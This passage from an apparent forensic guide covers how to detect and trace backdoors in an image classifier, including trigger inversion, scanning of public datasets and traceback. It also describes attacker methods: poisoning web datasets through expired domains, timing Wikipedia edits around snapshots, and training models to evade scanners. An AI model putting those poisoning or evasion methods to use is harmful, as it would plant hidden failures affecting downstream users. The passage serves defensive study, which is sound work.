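The classification loss is small when the model confidently assigns the altered images to the target class. The sum of the mask values measures the size of the patch, and λ sets the penalty for size. Suppose a patch of size 60 has a classification loss of 0.02 and a patch of size 15 has a loss of 0.05. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.62 and 0.20, so the search selects the small patch. With λ = 0.0001 they are 0.026 and about 0.052, so it selects the large one, which has a slightly lower classification loss.

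For each of the 43 classes, the investigators run the following search:

1. Start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean signs from the other classes and compute the total loss.
3. Compute its gradient and adjust the mask and pattern to lower the loss. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Raise λ if nearly all the images reach the target class, and lower it if too few do. Wang and colleagues aim for more than 99%.
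5. Repeat from step 2 until the patch stops shrinking, then record the sum of its mask values.

Wang and colleagues used training images for this, but test images gave similar results. The company can therefore use its own photographs of signs.

The table shows made-up results for seven of the classes. The median is 71 and the median distance from it is 9, so the divisor for the anomaly index is 1.4826 × 9, or about 13.3.

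| Class | Mask size after 10 steps | Final mask size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 310 | 15 | 56 | 4.20 |
| Speed limit 80 | 240 | 52 | 19 | 1.42 |
| Roundabout | 255 | 67 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Yield | 230 | 71 | 0 | 0.00 |
| No entry | 290 | 76 | 5 | 0.37 |
| Priority road | 275 | 80 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Stop | 330 | 88 | 17 | 1.27 |

Only "speed limit 50" exceeds the cut-off of 2. The investigators would then test its patch on several hundred new signs and compare the size of its mask with the smallest masks from clean reference models.

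The results for real traffic signs were similar. The attacker's white square covered 16 pixels, and *Neural Cleanse* recovered a patch with a mask size of 14.7 in the same corner. The method also found squares with randomly coloured pixels, triangles and checkerboards. It failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The recovered patch was then about as large as those for untargeted classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

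The index also became unreliable when backdoors targeted more than eight of the 43 classes, because the median itself began to shift. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every targeted class, so investigators should look at the patches and their sizes even if no class stands out.

### Deciding which classes to search

*Neural Cleanse* needs a separate search for each class, and for each pair of classes if the trigger might work on only one kind of sign. Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per class on a fairly small face-recognition network. At that speed, 43 classes would take about ten minutes and all 1,806 pairs more than seven hours, but larger networks take much longer.

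For models with many classes, Wang and colleagues suggested running only the first few steps for every class, then completing the search for those with the smallest masks. This shortcut can discard the target class. In the made-up results, "speed limit 50" has the second-largest mask after ten steps, so an investigator who kept only the three smallest would miss the backdoor. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found the same problem in real models, where the shortcut classified only 58% of their test models correctly. ABS, which picks suspicious neurons instead of classes, can similarly miss a backdoor. In one model, it ranked the neuron that controlled the backdoor 134th but followed up only the top ten.

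Shen and colleagues do not commit to one target class or source-target pair at the start. Their method is named after the multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing plays among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Each possible target class is an arm, and so is each pair of source and target classes. The sign classifier has 43 possible target classes and 1,806 pairs, for a total of 1,849 arms.

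K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller patch that works on more than 99% of the images, or when it reaches a time limit. K-Arm then runs one arm at a time, picking it at random 30% of the time and otherwise choosing the most promising one, based on how small its patch is and how fast the patch has been shrinking. A target class can therefore catch up after a slow start, while the patch for an untargeted class usually gets stuck at a larger size.

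(The printed formula for choosing an arm has the wrong sign for shrinkage. It subtracts the first patch size from the current one, so fast shrinkage lowers the score, contrary to the explanation in the text. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the published code.)

Running even two rounds on 1,849 arms is slow, so K-Arm can screen the arms first. In most backdoor attacks, the poisoned training images still show their original objects, and the model learns a weak link between those objects and the target class. The target's logit therefore tends to be fairly high even for clean images. When looking for triggers that work on all classes, K-Arm keeps only classes whose logits are among the top 25% for at least 65% of the clean images. In models with 1,000 classes, this reduced the candidates to about 20 without lowering accuracy.

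On models from the IARPA programme's second round, *Neural Cleanse* took more than eight hours per model, while K-Arm took less than six minutes. Reese and colleagues put the overall reduction in scanning time at 62% to 99% compared with *Neural Cleanse* and ABS.

K-Arm also improved accuracy. Its full version, which also checks whether a trigger works in both directions between two classes (a sign of natural similarity), was about 90% accurate on 3,231 models with patch triggers or no backdoor. An exhaustive search can do worse because it keeps shrinking the patches for untargeted classes too, and some become small enough to look like triggers. K-Arm can still miss some backdoors, because the target class never had the smallest patch in about 10% of the tampered models that Shen and colleagues sampled.

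An attacker can interfere with the screening by training the model to keep the target's logit low on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on ten models, detection fell from 100% to 70% and accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%. Stronger interference reduced detection to 40% and accuracy to 65.5%, which would make the model hard for a supplier to sell.

### Triggers that are not patches

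A colour filter changes every pixel, so its mask covers the whole image and receives the maximum size penalty. A warp moves pixels, and no single mask and pattern can describe that for every image. K-Arm makes the search faster but uses the same formula, and Shen and colleagues left filters and other large triggers to future work.

FeatureRE handles these triggers by also examining the network's internal values. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that earlier methods miss style changes because they constrain only the pixels. In a backdoored model, the internal values of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, meaning that certain combinations of neuron values are nearly the same for all of them. Suppose a neuron's values are 0.3, 2.1 and 1.0 for three clean signs. If a colour filter raises all three to about 4.0 and the model then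 chooses the same class each time, the neuron is probably part of the shortcut. FeatureRE searches for a small change to the image that produces such constant values and leads to the target class. Its reported detection accuracy is 93% in tests that included patches and warps.

UNICORN assumes that every trigger replaces part of the image when the image is represented in the right way. A sticker replaces pixels. Another trigger might replace certain frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the picture. UNICORN therefore searches simultaneously for a mask, a pattern and a way of converting the image into another representation. It applies the mask and pattern in that representation and converts the result back into pixels.

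In tests on eight attacks, the triggers that UNICORN recovered had an average success rate of 95.6%. This is not the rate at which it detects poisoned models. Its search can change the whole picture in so many ways that it may also find effective triggers in clean models. An investigator would therefore need to run it on clean reference models before treating a high success rate as suspicious.

### Results in the IARPA programme

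The programme's image rounds are a good test for the sign classifier because their models recognised artificial traffic signs against street scenes. The teams had to scan test models on a government server without knowing which had been tampered with. In most rounds, they had an average of about ten minutes per model. Reese and colleagues list the following ROC-AUCs for the trigger inversion methods of teams led by Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI International. A dash means they list no result.

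| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

K-Arm came from the Purdue team and scored 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds. SRI's TopoTrigger instead favours patches with few connected pieces, since a real sticker rarely consists of scattered dots, and produces several dissimilar candidates for each model. A second network, trained on known clean and tampered models, then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so an investigator with only a few reference models should expect worse results.

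Indiana's scores show that trigger inversion does not work well when automated. Its August 2020 entry had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 from answering "50%" for every model. The entry ranked tampered models above clean ones more often than chance, but it must have been extremely confident in some wrong answers. An investigator with only one suspect model could not tell from the confidence whether the answer was right.

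The scores also depend on the backdoors in the test collections, where the triggers were mostly polygons and photo filters.

### CLIP-Inspector and images from outside the task

Most inversion methods need clean images from the model's own task. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside that task. It is designed for CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions. Companies often adapt CLIP through prompt tuning, which leaves the main network unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the descriptions for each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in the extra network and use a barely visible change to the whole image as the trigger.

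A search for small patches is unsuitable for such triggers, because it tends to change a few pixels by a large amount. CLIP-Inspector lets every pixel change but limits each change to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Start with a random faint pattern and add it to a batch of 32 unrelated images.
2. For each image, compute the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit.
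3. Adjust the pattern to increase the average gap, then cut any change above the limit back to it.
4. Go through the 1,000 images once, which takes about 32 steps.
5. Measure the pattern's success rate on images that the search did not use.

DeBackdoor uses the same kind of gap in its black-box search, where it produced stronger triggers than the usual classification loss. In a comparison on four datasets, the patterns recovered for the true target had an average success rate of 91.1%, against 81.5% with the usual loss. The average for other classes was 4.6%.

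CLIP-Inspector then combines each class's success rate with its final loss from the search. It converts both to standard deviations from the average across all classes, then subtracts the loss from the success rate. For example, a class 3.5 standard deviations above average in success and 2.5 below average in loss gets a combined score of 3.5 − (−2.5) = 6. The method rescales the combined scores in the same way and flags the model as backdoored if any class's rescaled score reaches 2.

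Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly, missing two backdoored models and wrongly flagging one clean model. All three errors occurred on tasks where the model separated the classes poorly. CLIP-Inspector's ROC-AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another inversion method, and 0.495 for *Neural Cleanse*. It scanned 50 classes in less than an hour, while the other two methods took eight and six hours.

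Ten clean models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate. As with the anomaly index, one class out of many can score above 2 by chance. Investigators should therefore set the cut-off using reference models, as Jindal and colleagues also recommend.

Searching with pictures of dogs and furniture can reveal a trigger that works on any image, but it would probably miss a backdoor in the sign classifier that works only on stop signs. The company could run the same search on its many stop-sign photographs. Nobody has shown that the published error rates would apply to the sign classifier, since all the test models were versions of CLIP.

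### Small fine-tunes as probes

*LoRA as Oracle* describes a way to find the target class without first reconstructing a trigger. Arazzi and Nocera freeze the suspect network and train a low-rank adapter, the same kind of add-on they use in their membership test. The adapter changes one layer through the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers (2 × 512 × 8), while the layer itself has 262,144.

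The investigators train one adapter for each class and measure two things:

- Energy is the size of the adapter's change relative to the size of the original weights.
- Alignment is how closely the change points in the same direction as those weights.

A backdoor has already prepared the network to choose its target class, so pushing the network further toward that class should take a small change (low energy) in a direction the weights already support (high alignment). The class score is therefore alignment minus energy, both measured in robust standard deviations from the median. A class with an alignment of 3.0 and an energy of −2.5 would score 5.5, while an ordinary class with 0.4 and 0.1 would score 0.3.

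Arazzi and Nocera run this test twice, once on a small set of clean images and once on artificial images generated from the model. The result is more reliable if both runs rank the same class first. This happened in about 70% of the tampered models, and the class was correct in 98% of those cases.

In the main comparison, the new method identified the true target in 86.7% of tampered models, compared with 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for *Neural Cleanse*. The new method was right for every residual network trained on German traffic signs but for only 67% of vision transformers, a newer type of network. The figure for *Neural Cleanse* is far below its original results, partly because the comparison included warps. Poorly chosen settings can also weaken *Neural Cleanse* considerably.

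All these figures apply only if the model has a backdoor. On 48 clean models, the two runs agreed on a class 25% of the time, which would be a false alarm. The rate was 41.7% for models with ten classes and 8.3% for those with 43 or 100. The lower rate is the relevant one for the sign classifier, but it is based on two false alarms among 24 models.

The attackers had also poisoned 20% of the training images, whereas the 400 altered benchmark images in the earlier example would be about 1%. At that lower rate, in tests on small photographs, the method named about three of the ten classes as suspects on average, but the suspects included the true target only 42% of the time. With a clean-label attack, both runs ranked the wrong class first in most of the networks. Failing to find a suspicious class would therefore do little to rule out a small number of poisoned images in public data.

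### Comparing the recovered trigger with the stickers

An investigator may want to match a recovered trigger to one of the stickers in the logs, which works best for simple patches. *Neural Cleanse* recovered a traffic-sign patch in the right corner and of nearly the right size, but many of its pixels were coloured, while the attacker's square was white. The penalty on size also removes any part of a trigger that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. In two face-recognition models, the attackers had designed triggers to excite particular neurons and then retrained the network. The original triggers covered about 3,500 pixels, but the recovered ones had mask sizes of 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the image.

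Faint triggers may not be recognisable. The patterns from CLIP-Inspector changed the images so little that a person would see little or nothing unusual. The altered images averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1.

A 2024 competition tested how well people can identify triggers with the help of such tools. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in a photo classifier, and entrants produced visualisations meant to reveal the triggers. The organisers then surveyed 100 people to judge how helpful the visualisations were. The entries set a new record on an existing benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably was still difficult.

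People can also see a trigger where there is none. Shen and colleagues recovered a small pattern that made a clean model confuse two similar signs. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign, so the model had responded to a normal feature. Someone who expected a sticker might have mistaken the pattern for one.

The neurons that two triggers activate are a better basis for comparing them than their appearance. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, Wang and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most strongly to a trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of these neurons was 43 for clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the attacker's. The two triggers looked somewhat different but activated the same neurons.

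To apply this test to the company's stickers, the investigators would use the recovered trigger to select the neurons, then measure their activation on 200 clean stop signs, the same signs with the incident sticker, and the same signs with an unrelated sticker of equal size. If only the incident sticker raises the activation to nearly the level that the recovered trigger produces, both probably work through the same shortcut. This would not show that anyone planted the shortcut, because a natural trigger could produce the same pattern.

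### Triggers that defeat inversion

Every inversion method considers only certain kinds of change and can miss triggers outside that range. A search for small patches misses large ones, and a search for patches misses filters and warps. Methods that search for a wider range of changes find more triggers but are also more likely to make clean models look suspicious. Jindal and colleagues did not test semantic triggers, such as an everyday object in the scene.

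A single search may also miss some triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same class, each in a different position, one run of *Neural Cleanse* found only one. All nine had success rates below 5% only after three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it. Investigators who find one trigger should therefore remove it from a copy of the model and search that copy again.

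Gradient searches, like query searches, work only if a partly correct trigger has some effect on the model. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a method from the Indiana team that makes backdoors harder to find in this way and evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the attack.

Jindal and colleagues tried a similar defence against their own method, CLIP-Inspector, by training models to ignore slightly altered copies of the trigger. The attack success rate dropped by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. The different outcomes suggest that how the attacker narrows the trigger matters a lot, so an investigator can't assume that hiding a backdoor always weakens it.

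Triggers that vary from image to image are also hard to reconstruct, because no single pattern works on every image. K-Arm's screening step can sometimes still flag the model, since it uses only the logits of clean images. It flagged all four traffic-sign models with such triggers and none of the four clean ones, though this is a very small sample.

Inversion cannot recover a trigger if the attacker didn't use one. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) make this point about feature collision and other poisoning that targets one or a few chosen images. The weights alone may then give no clear lead, and investigators would have to look for the poisoned examples in whatever training data they can find.

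## Searching public training data for the poison

If the supplier picked up the poison from a public dataset, copies of it may still be online. Investigators first need to identify the likely dataset from the supplier's description or from membership tests. They can then check whether anyone altered the files, train a model on them to see whether it learns the same backdoor, and try to trace the backdoor to particular images. Most of this work needs no access to the suspect classifier, though having its weights makes several steps more reliable.

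### How poison reaches a public dataset

Small datasets such as the German traffic-sign benchmark come as an archive of image files. Many web-scale datasets are only lists of links, each with a caption or label, and every user downloads the images from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can buy domains that have expired since the publisher collected the links, then serve altered images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the poison, although the list hasn't changed. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different images at the same link.

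For $60, researchers could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images. That is about 40,000 images, far more than an attack needs. An attacker can't edit the captions, but can choose images whose captions already name the desired wrong class. The researchers simulated this by replacing 1,000 such images in their own copy and training a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen photograph in 60% of attempts.

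Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. They could usually predict to within 30 minutes when the snapshot software would copy a given Wikipedia article. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon reverts it on the live site. They estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. The attack could affect an image classifier if its developer took pictures or captions from a snapshot.

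### Checking hashes, links and edits

If an official or older copy of the dataset exists, investigators can hash every image in both copies and list the files that differ. *Trainwreck* (2023) recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 for this. With the older MD5, an attacker may be able to pad an altered file until its hash matches the original's.

Suppose 400 of the roughly 39,000 training images in one online copy of the sign benchmark differ from the official archive. If 2,000 of the 39,000 are labeled "speed limit 50", random damage would put about 20 of the 400 changes in that class. Finding 380 there would be hard to explain as an accident, and the investigators could check those images for the sticker. It helps to compare decoded pixels as well as file hashes, because a mirror site may have converted every image to another file format, which changes all the hashes but none of the pixels. The label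 files need the same check because some attacks change only labels.

If a dataset is published as a list of links, investigators download the images again and compare them with any hashes the publisher stored. Most mismatches will have harmless causes. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues checked the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset against the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. If 1,000 of those were poison, that would be 1 in every 1,800 changed images.

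A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is resized, would remove many of these false alarms, but an attacker could also alter an image without changing its hash much. Carlini and colleagues instead looked for two signs of an attack together: the images on a domain had changed, and the domain had a new owner. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain hosting more than ten images showed both signs, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M either. But about 180 million of its images had changed, and they inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack.

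Investigators with a specific incident can narrow the search further by keeping only the changed images with a caption or label for the suspected target class, then looking through those for the sticker. For Wikipedia snapshots, the site's edit history shows which changes editors made shortly before the snapshot and reverted shortly after.

None of these comparisons can reveal poison that was in the dataset before the publisher computed the hashes. An attacker may have time to add it during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

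### What publishers have done since

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six datasets now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. The check is optional, and past practice suggests that many users will skip it. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them.

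Three of the datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023) stores a SHA-256 hash for each image in its CommonPool dataset and describes this as a safeguard against poisoning. But CommonPool contains links instead of images, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out, so users have to download 12.8 billion images from the web or use only some of them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this problem by storing the images, which it can do because they are in the public domain. Its maintainers sometimes replace an image with a similar one, so the exact version of the dataset still matters.

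The version of a public dataset that the supplier used may no longer exist. The original release of LAION-5B is no longer available, and *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a filtered subset that has replaced it. *Theia* (July 2026) described downloading Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that still consists only of links. Its software had to reject error pages returned as image files and replace each dead link with another from the list. Two people who download such a dataset a year apart will therefore have different training sets, and possibly neither will contain the images the supplier received.

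### Training a surrogate on the public data

When no clean copy is available for comparison, investigators can train a surrogate model to stand in for the suspect one. They train it on the public data as they found it, including any poison. They first test the surrogate on new stop sign images with the incident sticker pasted on. If it classifies them as "speed limit 50" and a surrogate trained on trustworthy sign images doesn't, something in the public data probably caused the misclassification.

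If the surrogate doesn't respond to the sticker, the data may still contain poison, although backdoors that rely on a fixed trigger and wrong labels usually carry over from one network to another. Any network that fits the data will learn to associate the trigger with the wrong label. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, planted 18 backdoors in a set of small photographs and trained two residual networks, one much wider than the other, on each poisoned set. Every backdoor worked in both networks, with attack success rates between 86% and 99.9%.

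Feature collision and related attacks depend much more on the victim's network. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds one chosen photograph with poisoned examples in the network's internal space, works well only if the attacker knows which pretrained network the victim fine-tuned. A surrogate built on a different pretrained network would probably represent those examples differently and classify the photograph correctly. Investigators should therefore try several plausible pretrained networks before concluding anything from a surrogate that behaves normally.

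Image processing can also prevent the surrogate from learning the backdoor. A small trigger may vanish if the investigators shrink images more than the supplier did. Many developers also shift and crop training images at random. Xiang and colleagues turned this off when training a network to search for poison, so that it would learn the trigger in its exact form and position. If the supplier planted the backdoor through private images or by editing the weights, training on public data will not reproduce it.

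### Spectral signatures

A surrogate that has learned the backdoor can help to find the images that taught it. Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), found that poisoned images tend to leave a trace in the network's features, the list of numbers its inner layers compute for each image. The method examines one class at a time:

1. Run all the training images with that label through the network and record their features.
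2. Subtract the class average from each image's features.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table of centred features.
4. Give each image a score, (centred features · top singular vector)², which measures how far it lies along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain.

In this made-up example, the class "speed limit 50" has eight images, each with only two features. The features average 4 and 5 across the eight images.

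| Image | Features | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 2, 6 | −2, 1 | 4 |
| Clean 2 | 2, 4 | −2, −1 | 4 |
| Clean 3 | 3, 6 | −1, 1 | 1 |
| Clean 4 | 3, 4 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| Clean 5 | 4, 7 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Clean 6 | 4, 3 | 0, −2 | 0 |
| Poisoned 1 | 7, 6 | 3, 1 | 9 |
| Poisoned 2 | 7, 4 | 3, −1 | 9 |

The squared entries of the first centred column add up to 28 and those of the second to 14, and the two columns are uncorrelated. The top singular vector is therefore (1, 0), and each image's score is the square of its first centred number. The two poisoned images have the highest scores.

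In the original experiments, this often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images at most one percentage point more often than a clean network did. Later attacks were harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, describes an attack that hides the trigger in correctly labelled images whose features resemble those of the clean images around them. The researchers gave the detector the class containing the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, and at best it flagged almost half.

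The method also doesn't determine whether a class contains poison. Every class has a direction of greatest variation, so some images score highest even in a clean class. Investigators have to look at the top-scoring images or test them in some other way.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering does include such a step. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the method takes the features of all images in a class from the second-to-last layer, compresses them to about ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups. It then measures how well separated the groups are with the silhouette score, which for one image is

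silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. In the example, the first poisoned image is 2.0 from the other poisoned one and on average 4.4 from the clean ones, which gives 0.54. A score near 0 would mean that the image lies between the groups. If the average for the class exceeds a cut-off, the method treats the smaller group as poison.

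The right cut-off depends on the network. Xiang and colleagues used 0.52 for their wide network and 0.29 for the compact one. They could choose these values only because they had clean training sets for comparison.

They also measured how well each method picked out the poisoned images when told the target class. Averaging their results over the 18 backdoors gives the following:

| Method | Wide: poison found | Wide: clean removed | Compact: poison found | Compact: clean removed |
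|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 89% | 10% | 47% | 15% |
| Activation clustering | 91% | 5% | 72% | 31% |
| Subtracting the trigger | 96% | 4% | 96% | 8% |

The percentages of clean images cover only the target class. Both older methods did much worse on the compact network, although the backdoors worked just as well there. So a surrogate may learn the supplier's backdoor and still show no usable statistical trace of the poison. Investigators should run these screens on more than one network, and on the suspect model if they have its weights.

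The last row is Xiang and colleagues' method. It searches for a faint pattern that moves images from another class into the target class when added to them, and changes the classifier's label for many target-class images when subtracted from them. Training images whose label changes after subtraction probably contained the trigger. Investigators who have recovered a faint trigger from the suspect classifier or from incident images could subtract it from the public images too. This wouldn't work with an opaque sticker, because the pixels underneath are gone.

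### Auditing the labels

An attack named FLIP changes only labels, so the poisoned images contain no trigger and their hashes would still match the originals. The attacker trains models on a conventionally backdoored dataset, then chooses false labels for clean images so that a new model's training follows the same path. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested defences against FLIP on 50,000 small photographs. Changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, made the model classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as "deer".

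An obvious check is to compare each image's label with the labels of the images most similar to it. The result depends on which network computes the features used to measure similarity, because a network trained on the false labels has learned to fit them. For a backdoor that made the model classify dogs as cats, the check had a ROC-AUC of only 0.546 with features from the poisoned model. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels. As a control, Dey and Islam trained the poisoned model's architecture on the correct labels, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.995, which shows that the false labels had made the features unreliable, not the architecture.

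A second audit compares each image with the average features of every class. Suppose an image labelled "speed limit 50" has a similarity of 0.40 to the average for that class and 0.75 to the average for "stop". Its suspicion score is 0.75 − 0.40, or 0.35. On the truck backdoor, a version of this audit found 90% of the false labels and wrongly flagged 69 correctly labelled images. Spectral signatures on the poisoned model's features wrongly flagged 11,145 images to find as many false labels, and activation clustering wrongly flagged 8,630.

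DINOv2 is a worse choice for activation clustering, though. That screen ignores labels and looks for a group of images that the network processes unusually, which happens only if the network has learned the trigger. When Dey and Islam switched activation clustering to DINOv2 features, its ROC-AUC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

Their most useful finding concerns how to choose an audit. They had each one delete 2,728 images from the dog-to-cat dataset and then retrained the model:

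| Audit, on DINOv2 features | ROC-AUC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Share of neighbours that disagree | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Class averages without outliers | 0.951 | 25.7% |

Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors, detected false labels slightly better than the class averages by ROC-AUC, but attack success after deletion was more than twice as high. ROC-AUC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, whereas only the few thousand ranked highest are deleted, and Confident Learning's top few thousand included far fewer of the false labels. Investigators therefore need to retrain the model to find out whether they have found the cause, rather than rely on the detection score.

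An attacker who knows about the class-average audit can make it perform worse than the cruder count of disagreeing neighbours. When the attacker chose labels to evade the audit, it caught only 1.4% of those labels, while the neighbour count caught 58.5%.

All these results come from one dataset, one network design and one trigger. DINOv2 works well on everyday photographs but may be less suited to tightly cropped road signs. The sign benchmark also has about 30 frames of each sign. If an attacker relabels all the frames of one sign, the 20 nearest neighbours of each may be other frames with the same false label, so a neighbour check would find no disagreement. Investigators can avoid this by excluding frames of the same sign from the comparison. The check still misses clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct.

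### Tracing one misclassification back to its cause

The screens so far look for images that seem out of place. Traceback starts from an incident and is used to find the training images that caused it. An older tool for this, the influence function, estimates how much a prediction would change if one example were missing from the training data. It works poorly on poisoning because the poisoned images act as a group. If 400 images create a backdoor, removing one barely changes the model because the other 399 remain.

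In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried influence functions on a simple patch backdoor in a set of small photographs. Precision (the share of flagged images that are poison) and recall (the share of the poison that gets flagged) stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Their own method removes innocent images in bulk until only the poison is left:

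1. For each training image, compute how the weights of the last layer would shift if the model had to give equal confidence to every class for that image. This approximates the effect of forgetting it.
2. Split the images into two clusters according to these shifts. Poisoned images tend to land together because they taught the model the same thing.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster. This means fine-tuning it to give equal confidence to all classes on that cluster while still fitting the labels of all the other training images.
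4. Show the new model the incident image and compute its loss for the wrong label. If the loss is no higher than before, the misclassification has survived and the cluster is innocent. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Set the innocent cluster aside, split the remaining images again and repeat. Stop when no cluster can be removed.

For the patch backdoor, the original model's loss for the attacker's label was 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98% confidence), while unlearning the poison raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). Backdoors took no more than four rounds, while Bullseye Polytope took about 11 because its poisoned images lie much closer to clean ones.

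Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 incidents for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in all nine. At those minimum rates, a search for 400 poisoned images would find 387 of them and wrongly flag about six others. The backdoor tests on images were easier than this example, though, because they poisoned 10% of the training set by default instead of 1%.

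Among the image backdoors, traceback had its largest advantage over spectral signatures on a physical trigger, a pair of glasses that activated the backdoor in a face-recognition model. Traceback had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 97.1%, compared with 43.2% and 67.4% for spectral signatures. The poisoned photographs that traceback missed had hardly contributed to the backdoor. When the team repeated the attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08%.

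Traceback can also indicate that poisoning was not the cause. An ordinary error or an evasion attack depends on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning either half of the data tends to disrupt the misclassification, and the method can't remove a cluster in the first round. In the tests, it correctly identified every evasion attack and ordinary error as not caused by poisoning. But Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an incident so that traceback implicates an innocent data provider, so a person should review the result before anyone acts on it.

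### When the model, the pipeline and the data are all guesses

These figures apply when the investigators have the true model, the exact training procedure and the complete training data. The delivery company has none of them at first. It can run traceback on a surrogate, with a guessed procedure and a public dataset, but the result then describes the surrogate.

Investigators first check whether the surrogate misclassifies the incident images in the same way as the suspect model. If it doesn't, there is no misclassification to trace. If it does, and clean surrogates don't, traceback can identify the public images behind the surrogate's error. To conclude that the same images affected the suspect model, investigators also need separate evidence that the supplier used that version of the dataset.

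A failed search is weak evidence that poisoned public data did not cause the incidents. Suppose the investigators initially think there is a 30% chance that it did. If it did, they estimate a 70% chance that they are examining the right dataset, a 60% chance that their copy still contains the poison and an 80% chance that the surrogate learns the backdoor. Even a perfect traceback would then find the poison only 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the time. Finding nothing would therefore lower their initial estimate from 30% to about 22%.

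Investigators who have the suspect's weights have one less thing to guess, because they can compute the shifts in step 1 on the suspect itself and make a copy of it unlearn clusters of public images. But training the copy to be unsure about images that contain the trigger would probably weaken the backdoor whether or not the supplier used those images. A weakened backdoor would therefore show that the images share something with it, but not that they caused it. Fine-tuning alone can also weaken a backdoor, so investigators should unlearn random clusters of the same size for comparison.

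### Retraining with and without the suspected images

The most direct way to test a list of suspect images, whichever method produced it, is to retrain the model without them. In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues, removing the images their method flagged cut the attack success rate of all 18 backdoors to 4.9% or less in both networks. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

For the sign classifier, the investigators could train surrogates on four versions of the public data:

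- the data as they found it
- the data without the suspected images
- the data without the same number of randomly chosen images from the same classes
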